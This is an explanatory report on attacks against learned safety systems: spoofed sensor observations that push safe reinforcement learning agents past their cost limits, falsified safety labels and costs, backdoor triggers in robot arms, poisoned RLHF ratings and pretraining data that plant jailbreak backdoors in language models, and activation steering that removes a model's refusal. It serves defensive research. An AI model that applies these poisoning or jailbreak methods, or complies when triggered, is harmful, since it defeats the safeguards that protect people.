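These improvements will take years to reach most aircraft. According to Murphy, the first standard suitable for certifying a new generation of receivers should appear in early 2027, and work on standards for the antennas has only just begun. Existing aircraft systems make some cross-checks, but their designers intended them for ordinary signal failures, and nobody has measured how well they work against spoofing. A receiver can also improve in one respect and not in another. The type with the highest recovery rate from position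 errors (95%) had the lowest from date and time errors (45%), although the types were exposed to different amounts of interference.

Even a receiver that detects every false signal can only reject the false position, not supply the true one, so the aircraft is left in much the same state as if it had been jammed. The false "pull up" warnings would stop, but the look-ahead system would have no satellite altitude and might be unable to warn of a real mountain. A receiver that rejects signals too readily will sometimes reject genuine ones, causing the same loss when there is no interference.

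## Why can false observations push a trained agent past its safety limit?

False observations can push a trained agent past its safety limit because training tends to leave it close to that limit, where a small mistake can carry it over. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually acts on whatever it observes, and many such agents have no separate part that judges danger. Their caution is built into the policy, and it works only while the observations are roughly true.

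Liu, Guo and colleagues gave an early formal account of this problem in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022). They studied agents trained to maximise reward under a cost limit, with a true cost signal throughout training. Once the agent is running, the attacker slightly changes the numbers the agent observes, but not its policy or its real surroundings. The same agent behaves safely when its observations are true, so the attack targets how it perceives the safety boundary.

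### Why the best policy uses its whole allowance

The argument applies to tasks in which unsafe behaviour earns more reward than safe behaviour. Liu and colleagues call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than any policy within the cost limit. Every tempting policy therefore exceeds that limit.

Suppose the pressure tank may spend an average of 5 seconds per run above 10 bar. Under a cautious policy it spends 2 seconds there and processes 100 litres, while under a tempting policy it spends 12 seconds and processes 150. If an operator used the tempting policy in a random 30% of runs and the cautious one in the rest, the average time above 10 bar would be 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5 seconds, exactly the limit, and the average output would rise to 115 litres. The same mixing would improve any policy that averages less than 5 seconds, so the best permitted policy averages exactly 5.

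Any false observation that raises this policy's expected cost then takes it over the limit. The proof assumes that the agent can choose between policies at random before a run, although Liu and colleagues say that most tasks do not need this assumption. The proof also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Liu's trained agents had almost no cost without an attack, but an agent can have zero cost and still be close to danger, like a car that is always driven just below the speed limit.

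### When a higher reward means more danger

Liu and colleagues tested a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" in simulation. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost if it crosses one or exceeds its speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for moving around a large circle but must stay inside a region smaller than the circle.

One attack chose false observations that would lead the agent to earn as much reward as possible. The agent had learned to earn reward, but it can earn more than the best permitted policy only by exceeding the cost limit.

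| Task | Normal reward | Reward under attack | Normal cost | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, Run | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 79 |
| Ant, Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

An alarm triggered by a drop in performance would not have detected the attack in four of the six tasks. It would probably have sounded in the other two, where the reward fell by 34% for the car and 83% for the drone. The attack relies on estimates of future reward and does not always find the higher reward that the theory allows.

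The same thing can happen to teams of agents. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, falsified the observations of three of the six agents in a simulated robotic-hand task. For one training method, the team's safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4 while its reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6. They recommend monitoring safety cost as well as reward, for example by comparing the predicted cost with the observed cost. This check works only if the attacker cannot also falsify the observed cost.

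### Why older attacks often left agents safe

Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning tried to reduce the reward, but an agent that performs badly is not necessarily in danger. A confused car may slow down, which lowers its reward but keeps it below the speed limit. Liu and colleagues tried an older attack that makes the agent's actions as different as possible from its usual ones. It reduced the reward well, but in the car's Circle task it caused fewer violations than random errors did. Even after they improved it by attacking only when the agent was already at high risk, the safety cost in the car's Run task reached only 3.7, compared with 184 for the reward-raising attack.

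*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) explains a similar failure in agents that learn from a formal description of their goal and safety rules. Such an agent gets one score for progress towards the goal and another for safety, and its overall score is the lower of the two. When a car is safe but still far from its destination, the goal score is the lower one. An attack that reduces the overall score therefore makes the car late without bringing it closer to a crash.

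In one of Jiang and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. Attacks designed to cause safety violations did so in 45% of runs when the attacker knew both the policy and how the robot moved, and in 20.8% when the attacker knew neither. Three older attacks caused violations in 6% to 7.2% of runs. The advantage was smaller for a simulated motor, where, with the largest errors tested, the attack without this knowledge caused violations in 22.4% of runs and the best older attack in 21.2%. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the safety rules and can alter every sensor reading.

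### How much harm one false observation can do

Liu and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the expected cost that a single false observation can add:

added cost ≤ 2Lε(p·C + γC/(1 − γ))

- *L* measures how sharply the policy reacts, meaning how much its probabilities of choosing each action can change for a given change in the observation.
- ε is the largest error that the attacker can add to the observation.
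- *p* is the probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step if the agent takes the most dangerous action available.
- *C* is the highest possible cost of one step.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A cost counts γ times as much for each step by which it is delayed.

The factor 2Lε limits the total change in the action probabilities. The bracket contains the worst cost that could follow, with *p·C* for the next step and γC/(1 − γ) for the maximum cost at every later step.

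For example, let L = 1, ε = 0.01, p = 0.1, C = 1 and γ = 0.9. Then 2Lε is 0.02 and the bracket is 0.1 + 9 = 9.1, so one false observation can add at most about 0.18. By comparison, an agent with the maximum cost at every step would have a total cost of 10.

Halving *L* or ε halves the bound, which favors smoother policies and more accurate sensors. Liu and colleagues also conclude that an agent should stay well away from unsafe states, since this reduces *p*. But in the example, reducing *p* to zero lowers the bound only from 0.182 to 0.18, because the formula uses the worst case at every later step, no matter how far away the danger is.

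An experiment gives better support for keeping a distance from the safety limit. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked simulated cars that drove more slowly than the standard car and earned a reward of 721 to 794, compared with its 853. The slower cars had a cost of zero with observation errors of up to 0.10. With errors of 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the standard car. The slower cars had learned by a different method, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

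If the attacker falsifies every observation, a second formula applies. With the same numbers, it limits the total cost to about 2.5 above the agent's permitted cost. If the error is 0.05 instead of 0.01, the limit rises to about 25 above the permitted cost, which is no use because the total can never exceed 10.

Zhu and colleagues extend the one-step bound to teams, where it grows with the square of the number of agents under attack. In their robotic-hand task, the cost grew more slowly, from 8.3 with one agent under attack to 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three.

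### An attack built from recordings

Liu and colleagues' strongest attacks use the agent's policy and its estimates of future reward or cost, which a developer could keep secret. Fan and colleagues' attacker has access to neither, and starts instead with 20 recordings of the agent behaving safely and a matching environment to practise in. From these, the attacker learns approximate models of the safety limit, the policy and how the robot moves, without querying the real agent. The attack still requires reading and altering the agent's observations while the agent runs.

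With the largest errors, the standard car's cost in the Run task rose from 0.1 to 257 in a 300-step episode, so the car was unsafe most of the time. In a separate driving simulator, the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9 while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. The attack led to a higher cost than random errors in 12 of 15 conditions, and in seven of those it also did better than attacks that used the agent's own estimates of reward and cost.

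Recordings of a different agent doing the same task worked about as well as the target's own, with a median cost 1.03 times as high across 33 comparisons. Keeping both the policy and its recordings secret may therefore help little if anyone else has published recordings of safe behaviour on that task. Fan and colleagues also tried corrupting the recordings before release, but this gave inconsistent protection and made the attack up to 25 times as harmful in the drone's Run task.

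Secrecy still has some value, since Jiang and colleagues' attacks caused fewer violations when the attacker knew less. Fan and colleagues also did not test recordings of a different task, or of a robot that moves differently. But protecting the connection between the sensors and the policy is a sounder defence, because the attack needs access to that connection.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of the 20 runs without an attack or the five with random errors of the same size. The researchers altered the robot's measured speed and turning rate and the data its software had extracted from the camera image, but did not try to deceive the camera itself. The test therefore covers an attacker inside the robot's software, but not someone standing beside the track. Fan and colleagues did not test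 any defence on the robot. The other studies of trained agents in this section used only simulations.

### Training against false observations

In adversarial training, the agent receives false observations while it learns, so it has to find a policy that stays within the cost limit despite them. Liu and colleagues gradually increased the size of the errors in the observations, because strong attacks at the start can stop the agent from exploring.

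Training agents against the reward-raising attack lowered their cost under that attack in all six tasks. In the car's Run task, the cost fell from 184 to 0.04, and the agent's reward without an attack fell by 11%. In the drone's Circle task, the cost fell from 20 to 2.4, but the agent's reward without an attack fell by 49%.

In theory, an agent that stays within its limit under the worst possible attack is safe from every other attack with errors of the same size, but researchers can train only against the worst attack they can find. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack whose errors are linked over time and can grow. In a task with a simulated rolling ball, an agent trained by Liu and colleagues' method had no cost without an attack, but a cost of 29.3 under this one. Xu and colleagues' training method, which was designed for this kind of attack, reduced the cost to 1.6.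 But their agents did worse than Liu and colleagues' in all four tasks against an older attack that aims directly at raising the cost, the kind Liu and colleagues' method was designed for. In one of those tasks, the cost was 15.6 instead of 8.6.

Another training method penalises the agent for reacting differently to similar observations. This makes the policy smoother, which should help according to the bound. Liu and colleagues found the method unreliable. In the ant's Run task it did not reduce the cost, and some variants produced agents that earned almost no reward.

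Fan and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they tested agents that Liu and colleagues had released. The table gives the average cost under their recording-based attack with errors of up to 0.10.

| Training | Car, Circle | Drone, Circle | Drone, Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, against the reward-raising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, against the cost-raising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
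| Smoothing, best variant | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Smoothing also reduced the normal reward, from 1,137 to 553 in one case. In the drone's Run task, adversarial training made the agent less safe under attack than it was with no defence.

The size of the errors may explain part of the disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' published tests, the errors were at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone, both in training and under attack. Fan and colleagues used errors two to four times as large. A defence that works against errors of the size used in training may fail against larger ones. Fan and colleagues also tested only one agent for each combination of task and defence, so chance may have contributed to the disagreement.

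### Learning what to avoid

Engineers can add a separate component that recognises unsafe behaviour instead of making the policy itself more robust. In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023) first train an agent to violate the safety rules as much as possible, and the agent learns to estimate how dangerous each action is. They then train a safety policy to behave as differently from this agent as it can. When the main policy proposes an action whose estimated danger is too high, the safety policy takes over until the danger has passed.

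In simulated navigation tasks, this system kept its safety score above 75% and scored higher than seven other methods. The score measures how much of the maximum episode length the agent completes before a violation. The safety policy is separate, so engineers can add it to an existing agent without retraining the agent for its task.

However, Rahman and colleagues always gave the system true observations when they tested disturbed actions and changes in how the environment behaved. With false observations, the system would estimate an action's danger for the wrong state, as the safety filters described earlier do.

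### Proving that an agent will stay safe

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size. Many certificates for reinforcement learning guarantee a minimum reward, as in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026). A guaranteed minimum reward does not protect against an attack that makes the agent unsafe by raising its reward.

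*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) presented the first method that certifies safety itself for agents with inputs such as camera images. The method divides the agent into one network that estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image and another that uses those positions to choose an action.

For a given size of error, the program calculates a set of actions that includes any a false image could make the agent choose. It simulates each one, then repeats the process with the next image for a fixed number of steps. If no path leads to an unsafe state, the program certifies that size of error and tries a larger one. The number of possible paths grows quickly, but false images can usually cause only a few different actions. Even over the shortest period, the program had to examine fewer than 5% of the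 possible paths.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated driving tasks, in which an unsafe state meant a collision or coming too close to another vehicle. Agents with ordinary training earned a high reward but received no meaningful certificate. Standard adversarial training also failed to produce one, and it often reduced the reward. Training the whole agent against false images, with extra training of this kind for the position-estimating network, gave the best balance between reward and certification.

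The guarantees cover only 5, 10 or 15 steps from a known starting state. They also require a deterministic environment and a simulator that correctly predicts the result of every action. The errors used in training were at most 3/255 of each input's range. An attacker who replaced the whole image would introduce errors far outside the certified range.

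## What happens when the labels that define "unsafe" are falsified?

A system trained on false safety labels learns the wrong safety boundary and applies it even when every sensor is accurate. This can make label poisoning harder to notice than sensor spoofing. A spoofed reading may conflict with a second sensor or with the observer's prediction, but after poisoning, the readings are accurate and the system follows the rule it learned. The error remains after the attack ends, until someone corrects the labels and retrains the system.

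### A route just over the limit

Suppose a program lets a delivery robot use a route if no more than 25% of past trips on it are labelled unsafe. One route is unsafe on 30% of trips, so 300 of every 1,000 trips should be labelled unsafe. If one in six of those is labelled safe instead, the program counts 250, which is exactly the limit, and allows the route. The result is the same whether the person who labelled the trips was careless or dishonest.

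| Trips that are really unsafe | False labels needed per 1,000 trips | Share of unsafe trips with a false label |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 1 in 26 |
| 30% | 50 | 1 in 6 |
| 50% | 250 | 1 in 2 |
| 100% | 750 | 3 in 4 |

An attacker needs to falsify the fewest records to open routes that are just over the limit. These are also the least dangerous of the forbidden routes, so opening one gains the attacker less. To open a route that is unsafe on every trip, an attacker would have to falsify three-quarters of its records, and even a brief spot check would probably expose that.

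Labeling errors are dangerous when they all point the same way, as did the small sensor errors that deceived the vehicle's safety filter. If one in six safe trips were also labeled "unsafe", so that the errors ran in both directions, the measured rate would rise to about 37% and the program would still forbid the route.

In reinforcement learning, safety labels can become the cost signal. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator labels short stretches of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe, and a program uses the labels to estimate how likely each step is to be safe. A step gets a cost if that probability is below one half. The method assumes that a stretch containing an unsafe step is always labelled "unsafe". If the program estimates each step separately, an unsafe step gets no cost once more than half of the stretches that contain it are labelled "safe", so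 the agent has no reason to avoid it.

Spam filters and network intrusion detectors, which Barreno and colleagues had in mind in 2006, faced this problem early because some of them kept learning from mail and traffic that attackers could send. Correct labels did not always protect them. If a spammer sends messages full of ordinary words, users rightly mark them as spam, and the filter may learn to block legitimate mail containing the same words. A detector that learns what normal traffic looks like may need no labels, but an attacker could still try to shift what it treats as normal by gradually changing the traffic.

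### How far false costs can move a policy

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu (2019) worked out how false costs affect Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method. The learner keeps a table of the total cost it expects from taking each action in each state and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later costs counting for less. In each state, the policy picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

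Learning still converges if the false costs are bounded and consistent, which means that the same action in the same state always brings the same false cost. The table then settles just as it would if those costs were true, so the training process gives no sign of trouble. Huang and Zhu also limit how far the table can move:

largest change in the table ≤ largest change in a cost ÷ (1 − β)

Here β is the discount factor, written γ in the previous section. If β is 0.8, changing each cost by up to 1 changes each number in the table by at most 5. A small falsification therefore changes the table only slightly, but it can still change the policy if two actions are almost tied. Similarly, a few false labels can open a route that is unsafe on 26% of trips.

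This limit gives a *robust region* around the true costs. Any policy that an attacker might want requires some minimum change to the table, and the region's radius is that change multiplied by 1 − β. If every false cost lies within this radius of the true one, the learner cannot end up with the attacker's policy.

One example is a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and a valve that the agent can open or close. When the reservoir is full, closing the valve costs 30 because of the risk of overflow, while opening it to generate electricity costs −5, which is a gain. With true costs, the agent learns to open the valve at the high and middle levels and close it at the low one. The attacker wants the agent to close the valve when the reservoir is full. With β at 0.8, this would require at least one number in the table to change by 17.66, so the radius is 0.2 × 17.66, or 3.532. An attacker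 who can change costs by no more than 3.5 cannot succeed.

The protection in this example is greater than the published radius suggests. In the model, a full reservoir stays full while the valve is closed, so keeping it closed costs 30 at every step, or 150 in total after discounting. The best policy has a total of about −26.6. If no cost changes by more than *x*, each total can move by at most 5*x*, so the gap of about 176.6 between them can shrink by at most 10*x*. Any falsification below about 17.66, five times the published radius, must therefore fail to make closing the valve the better choice.

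The radius applies to one target policy at a time, so a defender has to know which policy an attacker would target or calculate a radius for every dangerous one. The radius is most useful when there is a limit on how much a cost can change. A binary safety label provides no such limit, because a single false label turns the highest cost into the lowest.

A false cost in one state can also cause damage in another. In the reservoir example, changing the cost at the middle level could make the agent open the valve at the low level and waste water that the operator needed. In a 2020 example from Huang and Zhu, a learner estimated the future cost of each of 20 states in a row. Raising the cost of the last state from 1 to 20 distorted the estimates for other states too, partly because the learner fitted one simple curve to the whole row. An inspector who checked only the costs of the most dangerous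 states could therefore miss the false one.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that how much an attacker must falsify over a whole training run depends on the environment. In some environments, an attacker can make the target policy look best while leaving the rewards for following it unchanged. The attacker then needs to falsify a reward only when the learner strays from that policy, which happens less and less often. In other environments this is impossible, and the total falsification has to grow in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard learner with no special defence. The proof covers environments whose rewards and movements between states follow a linear model, but gives no guarantee for real environments that such a model only approximates.

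### Triggers planted in training

Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which makes a system misbehave only when a particular feature, the *trigger*, appears in its input. *PNAct*, the first section's example of a policy attack, tested this on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards and keeping their average cost per run at or below 25. In one test with a car, the average cost was 16.7 without the trigger and 46.8 with it, while the reward rose from 16.9 to 26.6. Across 45 combinations of robot, training method and frequency of triggered runs, there were 40 in which the robot exceeded the cost limit only when the trigger was present, and did so without losing reward.

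The attacker in these tests trained the agent and handed it over, as might happen when a company outsources training or downloads a finished model, but did not falsify a cost signal. A separate monitor with a true cost signal could therefore still register violations as they happened. It would need data from many runs, because the costs varied so much that one bad run would prove little. The researchers tested no defences, and ruled out two existing ones because they were designed for other kinds of attack.

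A company that trains its own robots may still depend on other people's data. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial robot arms that had learned to sort screws and pack parts from human demonstrations. The researchers altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the total, so that the arm would drop an item when a certain everyday object was in view. The arms completed 8 to 10 of every 10 runs when the object was absent and dropped the item in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs when it was present.

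The researchers argue that dropping a screw need not break any limit on speed, force or position, so a safety filter that checks only those limits would not intervene. They report no runs with such a filter.

The paper compares two defences, with five runs for each version. After further training on clean demonstrations, the arm still made the planted mistake in three or four of the five runs and never completed the task. The other defence searches the camera image for suspicious objects outside the work area and removes them before the policy receives the image. With this defence, the arm completed the task in all five runs, but the same table also lists one successful attack, which is hard to reconcile with that result. On a small onboard computer, the defence reduced the number of cycles completed in ten minutes from 32 to 29. It would not catch a trigger on the part that the arm is handling,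 or one in a verbal instruction.

### False ratings from people

Chatbots learn some of their caution from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same request and choose the less harmful one. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. False ratings can therefore distort the standard the language model learns to meet.

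Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator by altering a public set of ratings from Anthropic. They added a trigger to some requests and swapped the ratings of the two answers to each. Falsifying 0.5% of the ratings (212) cut the reward model's accuracy at picking out the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. With 4% falsified, accuracy fell to about 30%, so the reward model usually scored the more harmful answer higher. Its accuracy on requests without the trigger held up even with 10% falsified.

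Corrupting the language model itself was much harder. It required falsifying about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. After the annotators finish, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so a dishonest annotator can't choose or rate those answers. Fewer false ratings were enough when training ran longer or the attack covered only one harmful topic. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open how RLHF resists poisoning and how general that protection is.

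Training methods that skip the reward model may be easier to attack. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the language model directly on the ratings. According to *SAFER* (2025), earlier researchers planted a backdoor through this method by inserting poisoned comparisons that made up 0.5% of the data. Another method trains a model to copy example answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) falsified 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack then succeeded on over 90% of requests with the trigger and almost none without it.

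### When the number matters more than the share

For the delivery route, only the share of false labels matters. Fifty false labels in 1,000 have the same effect as 5,000 in 100,000, so adding honest records dilutes a fixed number of false ones. Backdoors in language models seem to depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share. In the largest experiment on this so far, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training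 text.

When the trigger appeared, these models only produced gibberish, which is easy to measure but has little bearing on safety. In a smaller but more relevant experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples in which it complied when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

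This is probably because the trigger does not appear in the clean examples, so they cannot teach the model to ignore it. Each true record of an unsafe trip, by contrast, raises the route's measured rate and so counteracts the false records.

Continued training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor could survive later training on clean data and worked more often in larger models.

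Anthropic says in its summary of the 2025 experiment that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It still considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. This order helps only a defender who knows what to look for. Someone checking random documents from the largest training set would need to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250, assuming all documents were about equally long.

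### Knowing where a label came from

A good provenance record shows who assigned each label, when, and on what evidence. If one person's labels turn out to be false, the operator can remove them all and retrain the system. Without such a record, the operator may have to either discard the whole dataset or keep using it with the false labels included.

A label's provenance also shows who could have falsified it. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that an attacker's access depends on how developers acquire their ratings. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same annotator wrote each request and ranked the two answers to it. Their simulated attack needs control of both steps, because the request carries the trigger and the ranking rewards the harmful answer. They suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that an attacker would need an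 accomplice.

A signed label can still be wrong, because the signature shows only who assigned it.

### Asking more than one person

Suppose three people independently label every trip on the route, each calls one in six unsafe trips safe, and the program uses the majority label. The majority label would be wrong on only about 7% of unsafe trips. The measured rate would then be about 28%, and the program would correctly forbid the route. If one labeller were dishonest, the other two would outvote them whenever both were right.

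A majority vote among three labellers works only if their mistakes are independent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives evidence that they may not be. People's harm ratings could differ by 100 points between two requests with the same dangerous content but different wording. If the wording misleads all three labellers, the majority vote will be wrong too. The paper suggests showing people the same content in different words to see whether their ratings change, and having experts review ratings that need specialist knowledge.

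Repeated labelling also triples the cost. An operator could save money by using it mainly for routes near the limit, where a few false labels change the decision.

### Training with some false labels

Some training methods are designed to tolerate false labels instead of preventing them. *SAFER* mentions several that filter suspicious ratings, some by comparing the judgements of more than one model. *CleanRM* (2026) starts from a large set of unreliable ratings and adds a few that are known to be clean.

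When danger is rare, filtering may remove the most important warnings. A true report of an unusual accident disagrees with most of the data, so it may look just as suspicious as a false label. An attacker who falsifies only borderline cases may also escape the filter, since honest people disagree about those too.

### A trusted sample

The most direct check is to have people who had no part in the original labeling carefully relabel a small random sample. If 50 of the route's 300 unsafe trips are labeled "safe", and the records then list 750 trips as safe, one in 15 of those "safe" labels is false. An inspector who rechecks 45 of these records at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. Finding one does not prove an attack, but it is a good reason to check more before allowing the route.

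*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a training method that learns from recorded behaviour and calibrates its safety guarantee using a small random sample of recordings labelled safe or unsafe. In the experiments, the labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so they contained no human error. In practice, such a guarantee depends on the people who label the sample, and an attacker who could falsify those labels would undermine it.

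Testing the finished system on trusted cases can reveal a misplaced boundary, but it will probably miss a backdoor unless the test includes the trigger. The poisoned reward models were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary requests. Guard models that learn from labelled text could also be poisoned and still pass an ordinary test.

Rechecking the training labels gives the defender a better chance. If 0.5% of the ratings are false, a random sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But the inspector still has to recognise it, and a false rating could easily pass for an ordinary difference of opinion, because even the clean reward model failed to match about a quarter of the human choices in this dataset.

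## When a language model complies with a harmful request, has it misjudged the harm?

A model that complies with a harmful request has not always misjudged the harm. Researchers have found one signal inside several open language models that tracks whether a request is harmful, and another that tracks whether the model will refuse it. The two signals don't always match, so a model may comply even though its harm signal is high. In other cases, the model complies because the harm signal is too low.

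The answer affects the choice of defence. A monitor that reads the model's internal harm signal could stop a request that the model represents as harmful, but it would miss a harmful request that the model does not represent that way.

### Directions in a model's activations

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A model with 8 billion parameters might have 32 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token.

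A *direction* is a pattern of change in those numbers. To find one for harmfulness, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and average the activations for each set. Then they subtract:

direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

They usually scale the result to a length of 1. To score a new request, they multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling. A request with activations (4, 3) would score 4, which is closer to the average score of 5 for harmful requests than to the average of 1 for harmless ones.

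A high score shows only that the direction and harmfulness are correlated. To test cause and effect, researchers *steer* the model by adding the direction to its activations, or removing it, while the model runs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) steered 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing a single direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. Researchers came to call this the refusal direction and often assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

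### The cake and the bomb

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. They had noticed that the models refused far fewer harmful requests without those markers, which suggested that refusal might form at the markers.

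The requests the models got wrong were the most informative. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that a model accepted had activations like those it refused, and harmless requests that it refused had activations like other harmless ones. After the closing markers, activations grouped by the model's response instead, so accepted harmful requests looked like accepted harmless ones.

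This grouping could also mean that the model's assessment of harm had changed by the later position. Zhao and colleagues therefore extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction after the markers, and steered the models with each. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone were not enough to tell what each direction did.

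To separate them, the researchers added a question to each request: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

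They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes what the model judges harmful, while the refusal direction triggers a refusal without reversing that judgement.

The evidence is stronger for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" for the bomb, where the right answer was "Certainly". Since "No" is itself a word of refusal, adding the direction may just make that word more likely, which would explain both answers whatever happened to the model's assessment of harm. The test therefore shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the model's judgement of harm stays intact when researchers add the refusal direction.

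### Errors of judgement and errors of action

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the model still judges the request harmful, and that others change that judgement. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *HARC*. In the terms used here, a jailbreak that lowers only the refusal signal attacks the policy, while one that lowers the harm signal attacks the perceived boundary.

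A model can also misjudge a request and then register the harm while writing its reply. Chua and colleagues measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Even when the harm signal was low at the end of the request, it could rise while the model was writing a harmful reply, usually too late to stop the reply.

Similar failures occur without an attacker. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, but only 43.9% in rarer ones such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. Yet a harmfulness direction learned from the common languages still worked in the rarer ones, ranking a harmful request above a harmless one more than 85% of the time in most languages.

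The paper's title calls these failures of action, but that seems too simple. Harmful requests also had lower scores in the rarer languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. This is an error in the perceived boundary, even if the models still rank requests correctly by harm. A gauge that always reads 3 bar low also ranks pressures correctly, but it lets the tank pass its limit.

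The test from the first section, which restores the true signal and keeps the policy, gives mixed results here. When Aziz and colleagues raised the score by adding the direction, the models refused many more of the harmful requests but still answered some, which suggests a fault in the policy. The test is also imperfect, because the direction came from the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal. Adding it may have pushed the models directly towards refusing.

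### What safety training changes

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 pairs of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a raw model and the assistant trained from it. A simple classifier could already detect harmfulness from the raw models' activations, and training did not consistently make it easier to detect. But in all 18 pairs, harmful requests pushed the model more strongly towards words of refusal after training. In the tank example, this would be like connecting the cut-off switch to a gauge that already worked.

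Weng and colleagues also studied six models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal came only just before the answer began.

### Reading the harm signal directly

If the harm signal persists when refusal fails, a monitor can use it to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard checks whether a request's activations are closer to those of known harmful requests or known harmless ones. Unlike a separate guard model, it uses activations that the chat model has already computed.

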